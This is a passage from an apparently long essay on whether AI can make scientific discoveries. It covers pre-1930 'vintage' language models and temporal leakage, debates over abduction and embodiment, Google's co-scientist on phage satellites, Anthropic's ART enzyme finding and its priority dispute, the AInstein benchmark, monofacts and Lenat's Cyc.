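Astronomers knew of one small failure of Newton's theory. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and they could not account for about 43 seconds of arc per century of that turning, or one degree in some 8,400 years. They supposed that an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury. This was a sensible explanation, because the same reasoning had led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846, after Uranus strayed from its predicted path.

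Einstein needed eight years to turn his idea into a theory. In 1912 and 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann found equations very close to the right ones. They dropped them because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein then spent two years defending a worse theory. In November 1915, he submitted four papers in four weeks. The third explained Mercury's orbit, and the fourth gave the final equations.

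The 1911 cutoff is odd because Einstein had published the equivalence principle by then. A system trained on everything known in 1911 would have been given that principle and his argument that gravity bends light. It would still have to find the right equations, which is difficult, but the mathematics of curved space already existed. The 1901 version leaves more of Einstein's work to the system, since it requires a reinterpretation that nobody had yet published.

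### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has made the most direct attempt so far. His model Machina Mirabilis, also called GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters. Hla wanted it to arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity from texts written before 1900. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists four stages of training:

1. The model learned to predict text from 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) written before 1900.
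2. It continued on physics texts alone.
3. It practised on examples of physics questions with answers.
4. It received observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as radioactive decay, and had to reason about why its physics failed to explain them. The training procedure rewarded good reasoning.

The photoelectric effect was another of these observations. Light can knock electrons out of a metal. Brighter light knocks out more electrons, but only light of a higher frequency makes them faster. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light carries its energy in packets, each with an energy proportional to the light's frequency.

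*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that Hla's model once answered that light breaks up into a great many independent pulses, which comes close to Einstein's packets. But the answer lacks the link between energy and frequency, which explains the electrons' speed. The wording could also easily have come from the Victorian physics in the model's training data, since George Stokes argued in 1897 that X-rays are a long succession of independent pulses in the ether.

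Most of the model's other answers failed. 张 says it produced reasonable-sounding physics but usually imitated the phrasing of old texts without grasping how the phenomena were related. It failed even though Hla had already picked out the observations that mattered and told it that its physics could not explain them. A physicist in 1900 had to decide which of many unexplained observations were worth pursuing. For general relativity, Hla even supplied the thought experiment with the accelerating box.

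A better answer might have come from modern knowledge that leaked into the model's training. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note in *A Language Model from 1913* that Hla trained the model to follow instructions using answers that modern language models had written freely. Those models were trained on text about photons, and even a careful answer from one of them could hint at what Hla's model was supposed to discover.

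### Talkie, TypewriterLM and temporal leakage

Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the cutoff gets into a vintage model. Developers have to keep modern facts out at every stage, and so far none has fully succeeded.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They filtered the text with a program that looks for anachronisms. But when asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three of his laws, two of them with the wrong dates. Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in one place and to the larger model in another. The larger model also contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of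 Germany.

Modern material can get into the training data through a wrong date in a library catalogue or a later editor's introduction to an old book. Conventional software misreads so many letters in scanned pages that a model learns from the resulting text only about 30 percent as efficiently as from pages typed out by people, though simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70 percent. Newer AI software reads the pages better but sometimes inserts modern facts.

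Levine and colleagues then had to teach talkie to hold a conversation without modern examples. They made exercises from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they also used one Claude model to judge its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in lists, like a modern chatbot.

TypewriterLM, built by Luo and colleagues, has 7.2 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, which makes it better suited to Hassabis's test. Its developers were stricter about conversational training, where each example answer could use only words from a passage written before the cutoff, plus a short list of common words such as "the". Information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 still got into the model. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to library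 catalogues, which may list a journal under the year it began, so the filter let in later volumes.

That flaw is particularly bad for the Einstein test. For example, the *Physical Review* began in 1893, and a volume from the 1920s filed under 1893 would contain articles on general relativity.

Leaks are rare by one measure. Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events, and every model showed knowledge of fewer than 1 percent of the events after its cutoff. However, the best version of TypewriterLM gave fully correct answers for only 6.2 percent of the events before its cutoff, and talkie did so for 34.5 percent. A model that recalls so little of its intended training material will also recall little of what leaked in, and larger models should recall more of both.

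### Why failure proves little so far

These models do poorly even on science much easier than relativity. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on multiple-choice questions from school science exams. Most questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. The table shows the models before any training in conversation and, in Hla's case, before the extra training in physics.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
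|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

The model that Hla hoped would arrive at relativity did no better than guessing on the harder questions. The test's modern wording may be part of the reason. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test, about everyday situations, in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 percent and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66 to 54. But archaic wording would not make a model at this level able to do a physicist's work.

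Levine and colleagues have a better way to separate the effects of old data and small size. They trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on web text, using the same design and amount of computing. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, and about half the gap disappeared when they removed questions that someone in 1930 could not have answered. The two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. A fair version of the Einstein test could use such a twin as a control. If a modern model of the same size cannot discover anything comparable from modern knowledge, the vintage model's failure is no evidence about what larger models could do.

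They also tested whether talkie could learn computer programming, which it had never seen. It got a few example programs in Python and 100 attempts at each new problem. Its only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best one, it was given a program that moves each letter five places along the alphabet and had to write one that undoes this. It did so by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, which suggests some idea of how to reverse a procedure. Larger vintage models slowly got better at such problems but remained far behind models trained on the web.

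One objection is that a shortage of training text can't explain these models' shortcomings, because Einstein had read far less than any of them were trained on. At an ordinary reading speed, 22 billion tokens would take a person more than a century without sleep. This is a good argument that language models learn from text much less efficiently than people do, but it doesn't rule out compensating with more text and computing, which is how modern models got good at mathematics.

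For vintage models, though, more text is hard to find. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as able as the original ChatGPT of 2022. In April they were training one at the level of GPT-3, which they hoped to release that summer. By comparison, Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 models in 2024. The amount of text written before any cutoff date is fixed, so a vintage model may never match the best modern ones by training on text alone. Practice might close part of the gap. For example, a model could work on mathematics problems with a proof checker, much as AlphaGo Zero practised Go, without learning anything from after its cutoff date.

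The existing collections also leave out much of what Einstein read, because talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mainly on English text and much of the important physics was in German.

### Disguising the episode

Since vintage models are so weak, a researcher might instead use a stronger modern model and disguise the history. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) did this with a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI. The experiment gave the model two competing accounts of the same observations and asked it to identify the reinterpretation, the account that changed what scientists thought the observations meant.

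Three of the five cases were historical. In one, distant exploding stars look too faint, either because the universe is expanding faster and faster or because dust dims their light. In another, a strange metal alloy is either a new kind of ordered solid or a cluster of ordinary crystals. The third compared Einstein's account with Lorentz's. The experimenters made up the other two cases. Each case appeared in its original terms, then with every name replaced, and then also without the figures on how well each account fitted the data. The model answered each question 12 times, and guessing would score 50 percent.

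| Case | Original names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no fit figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating universe or dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Einstein or Lorentz | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New kind of solid or ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two made-up cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All cases | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model did well with the original names and no better than chance without them. The exception was relativity, where it probably recognised √(1 − v²/c²) even with different letters. The experimenters conclude that on these cases it behaved as though it was recalling the right answer rather than judging.

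That seems right for relativity and perhaps for the alloy, but not for the made-up cases. The model cannot have remembered how those ended, yet it scored 83 percent with the original names and 25 percent without them. Replacing the names must therefore have removed something besides the chance to recognise a famous episode. Words such as "dust" and "crystal" carry a lot of ordinary knowledge about how things behave, and a physicist who lost them would struggle too. The experiment shows that this model needed familiar terms, but with only five cases and a fairly small model, it cannot show how much of their benefit came from memory and how much from meaning.

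### Zahavy's argument that language models cannot jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that larger language models would fail the Einstein test as well, because they lack one kind of reasoning. He uses a division that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made in the nineteenth century, which the planets illustrate:

- **Deduction** goes from a rule and a case to a result. From Newton's law and the positions of the known planets, an astronomer calculates where Uranus should be. If the premises are true, so is the conclusion.
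- **Induction** goes from many cases and results to a rule. Kepler's third law generalises from the distances and periods of several planets.
- **Abduction** goes from a surprising result to something that would explain it. Uranus is in the wrong place, so perhaps an unseen planet is pulling on it. The guess can be wrong, as it was with Vulcan.

In Zahavy's view, language models are very good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but neither kind of reasoning could have produced general relativity. Induction needs data that the old theory fails to fit, and Newton's theory fitted almost everything. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had hardly any error to reduce, and would probably have proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, as astronomers did. Deduction can't supply its own premises, and general relativity needed a new one, the equivalence principle.

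He concedes that a modern model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and might have spotted Grossmann's mistake. It might also notice, he says, that a constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's idea of time. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* adds that he accepts that models can do ordinary abduction, such as choosing the disease that best fits a patient's symptoms. But he thinks they can't invent an explanation that nobody has yet put into words.

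Zahavy argues that Einstein did this by imagining bodily experience. He pictured a person falling from a roof who feels no weight, and a physicist in an accelerating box who feels as heavy as on the ground. Because weight felt the same in the box as on the ground, he concluded that it had the same cause in both places. A language model has never felt heavy and has only other people's descriptions of the feeling. Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of this jump. As a remedy, he proposes a world model, a simulation of physical surroundings in which an AI can act, for example by cutting the cable of a lift to see what happens.

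If he is right, embodied knowledge matters for the most abstract physics as well as for lab skills such as pipetting, and reading can never fully replace it.

### Did Einstein need a body?

The falling man is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Textbooks had said for two centuries that everything falls with the same acceleration. Anyone could deduce from this, without ever having fallen, that if a falling man lets go of a hammer, it stays beside him as if there were no gravity. Einstein's new step was to make this a principle and rebuild physics around it. Imagining the fall may well have made the idea vivid to him, but it's hard to see why only a vivid sensation could have led him to that step.

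Experiments had shown that two supposedly unrelated quantities were equal to within one part in a billion. Someone looking for suspicious coincidences could have started there instead, and asked whether the two were the same quantity. In a reply to Zahavy, Michael Farmer calls this "identity abduction", the recognition that two separately developed ideas are one. He thinks that most scientific abduction may need a body, but that this kind does not.

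Zheng-Xin points out in another reply that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. He assumed that a certain kind of massless particle carries gravity and deduced most of the rest, so the equations do not depend on anyone's sense of weight. But Feynman already knew which equations he was trying to reach, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1911. His derivation shows that a mind without a body could arrive at general relativity, but not that it could have done so when Einstein did.

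*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, August 2026), a follow-up that summarises both replies, takes its own example from Max Planck. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed amounts, E = hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. This was as large a break with earlier physics as the equivalence principle, and Planck reached it by counting the ways to divide energy among oscillators, without drawing on bodily experience.

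This is a good counterexample, but Balani and Panda get the history wrong. They say that Planck acted because the older theory predicted that a hot object would give off infinite energy. That argument became important only later. In October 1900 Planck had found a formula that fitted new measurements, and he introduced the fixed amounts of energy while trying to derive it. His discovery began with something close to curve fitting, so it looks more accessible to a machine than either side suggests.

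They theorize that a system will give up a basic rule only if its errors have physical consequences for it. In their account, Planck could not live with his failure, whereas a language model uses the same computing power for a right answer as for a wrong one. They cite a test in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered every question about established results but only 17 percent of those that went beyond familiar examples. Its average uncertainty about the next word was almost the same for both sets of questions. This is evidence of misplaced confidence, which is a problem in a scientist, but a confident system can still have a new idea. They also have no measure of how Planck's failure affected him physically. And a failed experiment has consequences for an agent, because the result goes into its input and can change what it tries next.

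Luciano Floridi and colleagues raise a different doubt, that language models may only appear to perform abduction. Their training data is full of people's existing explanations, so a model can produce a plausible hypothesis by recombining them. Stokes's pulses are a possible example. A good vintage model would be the best test, because it could not recombine explanations that came later.

Particle physics also counts against the need for a body. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* looks at eight new concepts in modern particle theory and finds that four arose from mathematical problems rather than new measurements. For example, without a particle like the Higgs boson, the equations for certain collisions gave probabilities greater than one. Experiments confirmed all four ideas years or decades later. Zahavy is right that a theory can come before the data that support it, but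 these physicists were checking whether their equations made sense, which is the kind of work that AI became very good at during 2026.

Zahavy limits his claim about bodies to physical science and allows that a mathematician may explore an abstract landscape instead. The proofs of autumn 2026 therefore don't count against his claim, but he has to explain why theoretical physics, which is largely mathematics, should be so different.

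### Choosing an idea and staying with it

Shalyt and colleagues agree with Zahavy that Einstein started from principles, not from data about Mercury, but they do not think creativity is what AI lacks. They cite the unit distance and Jacobian results as evidence that models can make unexpected moves. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told *Nature* much the same about the unit distance result. 张 reports that he called the result a real conceptual advance with small new abstractions, though it still combined ideas from the literature.

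Shalyt and colleagues think the hard part is judging which new idea deserves years of work. Anybody can generate thousands of odd hypotheses, but a good physicist can guess how difficult each would be to develop, whether it would lead anywhere, and whether an experiment could prove it wrong. Physicists rarely write down how they do this, so models have little to learn it from. Lacking this tacit knowledge seems a more serious problem for models than lacking a body.

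Training may make the gap worse. Developers reward models for answers that experts approve of, and a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts until it succeeds. Einstein worked on relativity for about a decade, but a model trained to change its mind when everyone disagrees with it would have given up early on. Thomas Wolf's complaint about yes-men is similar.

The shift from formulas to bare prediction also makes anomalies easier to patch over. Newton's theory includes a definite law of gravity, so Mercury's orbit could count as evidence against it. If a neural network that predicts orbits got Mercury slightly wrong, its developers could train it more, much as earlier astronomers could always add another epicycle.

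Shalyt and colleagues propose a system that would try out temporary axioms, derive the consequences with algebra software, and change the axioms when it found a contradiction, whereas a proof checker keeps its axioms fixed. Einstein worked in a similar way between 1913 and 1915. Much of this process could run at computer speed, since contradictions between theories can be found without experiments.

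They also consider that the problem may lie in physics itself, because there may be no simple theories left to find, or none that anyone can test. If AI could rediscover relativity and find the laws of invented worlds, but still found nothing comparable about our own world, that would be a reason to think so.

Biology may not need such theories. Shalyt and colleagues note that simple laws are easiest to find where small-scale details can be ignored at larger scales, which is not the case in much of chemistry and biology. In those areas, accurate prediction without an explanation may be the best anyone can do. An AI that never managed to invent relativity could therefore still fulfil Amodei's forecast.

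## AI systems that reached results human teams already had

Vintage models are trained on data without later discoveries, but so far they have been too weak for a fair test. Another way to avoid contamination is to ask a strong modern model about a laboratory's unpublished result. The model can't have read the result, and the laboratory can check the answer. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried this on Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose hypotheses. In 2025 he and his colleagues reported that within days it had suggested a mechanism of gene transfer between bacteria that his group had spent about a decade establishing.

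### Heads without tails

The question was about phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Many phages have a head that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium so the DNA can enter. A given tail fits only certain bacteria, so it largely determines which species the phage can infect.

Phages have parasites called phage satellites, small genetic elements that take over a phage's machinery to spread themselves, according to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*. Every satellite that biologists had analysed before 2023 had a head made of phage proteins. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023) described a family that builds its own heads and takes only the tails from phages. These satellites, called cf-PICIs, occur in more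 than 200 species of bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance.

The puzzle was how identical cf-PICIs had got into different species, and even different genera. Penadés's group assumed at the time that a cf-PICI takes its tail from a phage infecting the same cell. Such a tail fits the kind of bacterium the cf-PICI is already in, so it should rarely carry the cf-PICI into a new kind.

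Later experiments showed that bacteria release heads that contain cf-PICI DNA but have no tails. These heads can't infect anything by themselves, but outside the cell they can join with loose tails from phages that infect other species. The DNA then enters whatever bacterium the tail fits.

### How the co-scientist chose its answer

Penadés's group asked the co-scientist why cf-PICIs, unlike other satellites, turn up so easily in different species, and what mechanism explains it. They also gave it the 2023 paper. The system, which *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes in detail, then worked roughly as follows:

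1. One agent searched the literature and proposed hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts.
2. Another reviewed each hypothesis, asking whether it was new and plausible and whether it explained what biologists had already observed.
3. A third ran a tournament. It compared hypotheses two at a time, and the winners gained points on an Elo scale like the one for Go players.
4. A fourth combined and revised the best hypotheses, which then went back into the tournament.

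None of these steps involves an experiment, so the ranking depends entirely on how language models judge written arguments, and they can find support even for wrong hypotheses. In one review, an agent assessed the hypothesis that cf-PICIs spread partly by means of tails and partly inside tiny bubbles that bacteria shed from their outer membranes. It listed several observations in favour, including that cf-PICIs insert themselves into bacterial chromosomes at places that phages do not use. But the mechanism that Penadés's group established needs only tails.

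Even so, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was correct. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* assesses the system's five best hypotheses and reports that some of the other four opened new lines of research in the group's laboratories.

Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, an interview with Penadés and his colleague Tiago Costa, introduces the hypothesis as one the system proposed "entirely on its own". Nobody gave the system the answer, but the question and the 2023 paper contained much of what it needed. The question included the fact that cf-PICIs differ from other satellites in how easily they cross between species, and the paper reported that they also differ in making their own heads and needing only tails. Someone who puts these facts together will soon suspect that the tails come from somewhere unusual. Penadés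 said afterwards that everything had already been published in different bits, and that the system had put them together.

The leading experts on cf-PICIs missed the connection for years because they believed that the tail had to come from the same cell. The co-scientist either rejected this assumption or did not take it into account. Experts' unwritten knowledge usually helps them, but here an unwritten assumption seems to have held them back, and a system trained on text did better without it.

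### Guessing and proving

"Days instead of a decade" compares two different jobs. Penadés's group had to discover the cf-PICIs, notice the same ones in different species, think of an explanation, and confirm it by experiment. The co-scientist only proposed the explanation. It could not have done this much earlier, because the paper that made the question answerable came out in January 2023.

Under the bottleneck formula, the speed-up depends on how the group divided its ten years, and nobody has published a breakdown. If the group spent four years looking for the right hypothesis, an instant answer would have cut the project to six years, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. If it spent only one year, the speed-up would have been about 1.1 times. Penadés has said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years, so the gain could have been substantial, though much smaller than the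 headline comparison suggests.

The group also had the advantage of already knowing the right hypothesis, so they could recognise it. A laboratory without that knowledge would have received a ranked list of plausible mechanisms and had to decide whether the first was worth several years of work.

### An enzyme system found in 21.5 hours

Amodei had argued that AI could have noticed the significance of CRISPR's odd DNA repeats years before people did. In September 2026 his company, Anthropic, reported in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found something similar. This was the first result from a biology group, with its own laboratory, that Anthropic had set up that spring.

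The group was looking for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use such enzymes against phages, and biologists have turned some of them into laboratory tools. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that they thought language models would help because conventional programs sort DNA sequences by features chosen in advance, and so miss unexpected oddities. A biologist reading the sequences might spot these, but the databases hold billions of proteins and double in size every four years.

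*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) gives the best account of the search. Anthropic's scientists wrote one brief asking Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. One Claude agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed the work, and agents could open new tasks. After 21.5 hours and 949 sessions without human input, the agents had collected about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases and examined 3,564 families of genes that might work with these enzymes. They filed 19 reports for people to read.

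One report came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and concluded that they belonged to a new system.

The system, which Anthropic calls ART, occurs in phages with unusually large genomes. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene, and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. CRISPR systems have a similar row of repeats, separated by short sequences that guide their enzymes to their targets. But ART lacks the *cas* genes, which encode those enzymes.

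Anthropic's scientists then tested ART in the laboratory and found that cells copy the row into a set of distinct short RNAs. In data other researchers had published on one phage, these RNAs made up as much as 8 percent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the phage probably uses them. But the scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system is for. Anthropic hopes ART might become a tool because the few known systems with the same combination of features can all cut, copy or paste DNA.

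ART is therefore roughly where CRISPR was in the years after 1987, when biologists had seen the repeats but didn't know their purpose. Biologists have far better methods now and could learn ART's function much sooner. But they will learn it from experiments, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) notes that human scientists do all the laboratory work at Anthropic.

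### The Copenhagen researchers' account

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he had described the pattern in unpublished doctoral work. His team had used Claude in that work. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that they used it often and gave it important findings, and that Mestre suspected Anthropic's discovery had drawn on those findings.

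His later comments were more cautious. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, quotes him as calling Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his team's, but he did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic maintains that its scientists gave Claude only high-level direction. It also replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see those conversations, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

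If that is right, Claude could not have learned of the Copenhagen work from those conversations, and its literature search could not have found the work because it was unpublished. The two teams may have found the same thing independently, as scientists often do, since the repeats are visible to anyone who reads the right stretch of DNA. Yoon and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats in the sequence itself, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent saw the pattern, though it does not rule out that something had led it to look there.

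Mestre's suspicion about human guidance is harder to assess. People chose reverse transcriptases as the subject and decided which of the 19 reports to follow up, so human judgement may have mattered more than the word "autonomous" suggests. But a laboratory head normally makes such choices, and no published evidence shows that anyone at Anthropic steered the agents towards ART.

Mestre has a strong claim to have seen the pattern first, but whether Claude found it independently matters more for the question of speed. If it did, Claude rediscovered in less than a day a pattern it could not have learned from any publication. Comparing that day with four years would be wrong, though, because the Copenhagen team was studying the system and did not spend all that time looking for the pattern.

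### AInstein

People heard about ART and cf-PICIs because the systems succeeded, so the two cases are weak evidence of how often such systems fail. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic test, with many questions chosen in advance from recent AI research papers. The original plan, described in a short workshop version, was to turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without their field's technical terms, so that a model could not recognise them. The full study used 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. A language model read each paper's abstract and wrote a problem statement that left out the solution.

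Another model then had to solve the problem without searching. It drafted a solution and revised it until the draft passed its own review, then sent it to a different model for further review. Most solutions took five or six model calls in total. A language model acting as judge scored each solution on whether it was feasible and solved the problem, and checked whether it matched the published one.

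The best solver, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, solved 70 to 79 percent of the problems, depending on the setup, but rediscovered the published solution at most 19 percent of the time. Mishra and colleagues conclude that models mostly solve problems in new ways instead of remembering the answers.

The rediscovery rate is more reliable than the success rate because it changed less when a different model acted as judge. The rediscovery rate fell only from 19.1 to 17.9 percent, while the success rate rose from 74 to 84 percent. For a weaker solver, the success rate rose from 44 to 67 percent. Nobody ran any of the proposed solutions, so "success" means only that the judge model rated the written proposals favorably.

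Twenty human researchers also compared the model's solutions to newer problems with human solutions, without knowing which were which. Leaving out ties, they judged that the model's solution dealt with the problem better in 73.5 percent of cases and was more original in 65 percent. But they agreed on which solution was better only slightly more than chance would predict. Text that a model has revised to satisfy a critic may also have an advantage over a short summary of a solution that somebody had to build.

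One rediscovery involved designing a memory for data arranged in hierarchies, such as family trees. Two models independently proposed the published paper's solution of storing the data in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows very fast with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches grows in a tree. Another problem was to speed up AI agents that work one step at a time. The published solution used a technique from computer processors, which predict what they will have to do next, start on it early, and discard the work if the prediction was wrong. The models instead suggested storing earlier results and making the code more efficient, which might help a little.

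Mishra and colleagues think this shows that models work well within a field but fail to carry ideas between fields. That may be true of the models they tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, but the best models now can do this, as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture shows.

Matching the published answer also matters more for some questions than for others. There are many ways to make an AI agent faster, so a solution that differs from the published one may be just as good. But bacteria exchange cf-PICIs in a particular way, so a hypothesis that proposes a different mechanism is wrong, even if it is original. A system that produced good-looking answers 74 percent of the time and matched the truth 19 percent of the time would work well as an engineering assistant, but its biological hypotheses would need a lot of testing.

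### Facts that appear only once

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (November 2026) proposed that a model's ability to guess something true that it has never read depends on how many of the facts in its training data appear there only once. They call these monofacts.

The idea comes from an old method for estimating how much remains unseen. A birdwatcher who has seen every species on their list dozens of times will probably not see a new one tomorrow. If many of the sightings were of species seen only once, more species probably remain to be found. The share of such sightings is a good estimate of the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species.

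Uzunoglu and colleagues illustrate this with training sets of four chemical compounds each. They sort the compounds by their elements, such as iron and oxygen (Fe–O) or silicon and oxygen (Si–O).

| Training examples | Different combinations of elements | Share of examples that are one-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Fe–O, Fe–O, Fe–O, Fe–O | 1 | 0% |
| Fe–O, Fe–O, Si–O, Si–O | 2 | 0% |
| Fe–O, Si–O, Si–O, Si–O | 2 | 25% |

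The last two sets are equally varied, but only the last contains a one-off. In a large training set with the same proportions, a 25 percent share of one-offs would suggest that about a quarter of future examples will be combinations the model has not seen. A well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things happen, will therefore reserve about a quarter of its probability for unseen combinations. With a share of zero, it will reserve almost none and mostly repeat its training data.

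Some of the new statements a model generates will be false. Earlier work used the same reasoning to explain why language models make things up, but it assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, a model could hardly ever discover anything, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues assume instead that science makes some unseen statements much more plausible than others. If half of the plausible statements are true, the model produces one falsehood for every discovery, and if only one in ten is true, it produces nine. Favouring safer guesses gives fewer falsehoods but less surprising discoveries.

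The researchers tested the theory by training two fairly small models on sets of known materials with between 0 and 100 percent one-offs. The models then had to name materials added to a public database after their training data ended. The more one-offs in the training set, the more of the new materials the models got right. The same happened when the task was to find a change in a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. The effect remained even when the number of different combinations was fixed, so variety alone does not explain it. It disappeared when the researchers trained the models three or five times on the same examples, which made the models' probabilities less accurate.

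When the researchers tested a model on unseen materials from the same database as its training examples, the extra one-offs led to both more discoveries and more false answers, as the theory predicts.

These discoveries are modest. The prompt listed the material's elements, the properties it should have, and some information about its crystal structure, so the model mainly had to work out the proportions. Counting only exact matches was strict, though, since another formula might have met the same requirements. It is unknown whether one-offs matter as much for a hypothesis like the one about phage tails.

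If they do, developers have a reason to want the unpublished part of science that Georgescu and Narayanamurti describe. Laboratory notebooks are full of observations that nobody has repeated. The theory is also relevant to r, the factor by which good choices reduce the number of experiments. If one plausible hypothesis in ten is true and nothing distinguishes it from the others, a laboratory will need about ten tests for each discovery, however quickly the model produces the list. To reduce that number, the model has to rank its guesses well, as the co-scientist did with its five best hypotheses about cf-PICIs.

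## Cyc and the attempt to give machines common sense

Even a complete set of laboratory notebooks would leave out what everyone knows, such as the fact that water runs out of a test tube held upside down. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began writing this kind of knowledge down by hand, in a form a computer could reason with. He called the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia", and worked on it until he died in 2023. He expected a machine with enough common sense to learn the rest of human knowledge by reading, and then to make discoveries of its own.

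### Why Lenat started with common sense

Lenat had begun with programs that make discoveries. AM, which he wrote in the 1970s, started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It arrived at prime numbers, among other things, though Lenat was the one who recognised them in the output and named them. Wolfram (2023) points out in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that a program can easily generate true theorems for ever, but that it is hard to tell which ones mathematicians will find interesting. AM ran out of interesting things to do, as did its successor Eurisko, which could also change its own rules of thumb.

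In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) attributed this to a shortage of ordinary knowledge. People learn new things by relating them to what they already know, and these programs had very little existing knowledge to build on.

Expert systems had a similar weakness. These programs used rules their developers had collected by interviewing specialists, and they could do very well within a speciality. Dendral, for example, worked out the structure of molecules from measurements. The formula C₂₀H₄₃N has about 43 million conceivable structures. Chemical theory and one kind of measurement reduced these to about a million, and chemists' rules for interpreting a second kind left only one. In the bottleneck formula, r represents this kind of reduction, since nobody has to test a structure that existing knowledge rules out.

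Expert systems made ridiculous mistakes outside their speciality. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a program for skin diseases that examines a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that people cope with the unexpected by falling back on increasingly general knowledge, and that programs needed such knowledge too.

### From an everyday fact to an inference

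Lenat's team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and mostly entered into Cyc what the writers had left out. For example, an article might mention that a furnace uses up coke to turn ore into metal, and its author would assume that readers can work out that the coke and the ore are each worth less than the metal. The team entered that fact, then the more general rule that the products of a commercial process are worth more than its inputs.

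*CYC* (Lenat, 1995), a later article with the same short title, gives more examples of common sense: nobody eats while asleep, other people's noses are normally visible but their hearts are not, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

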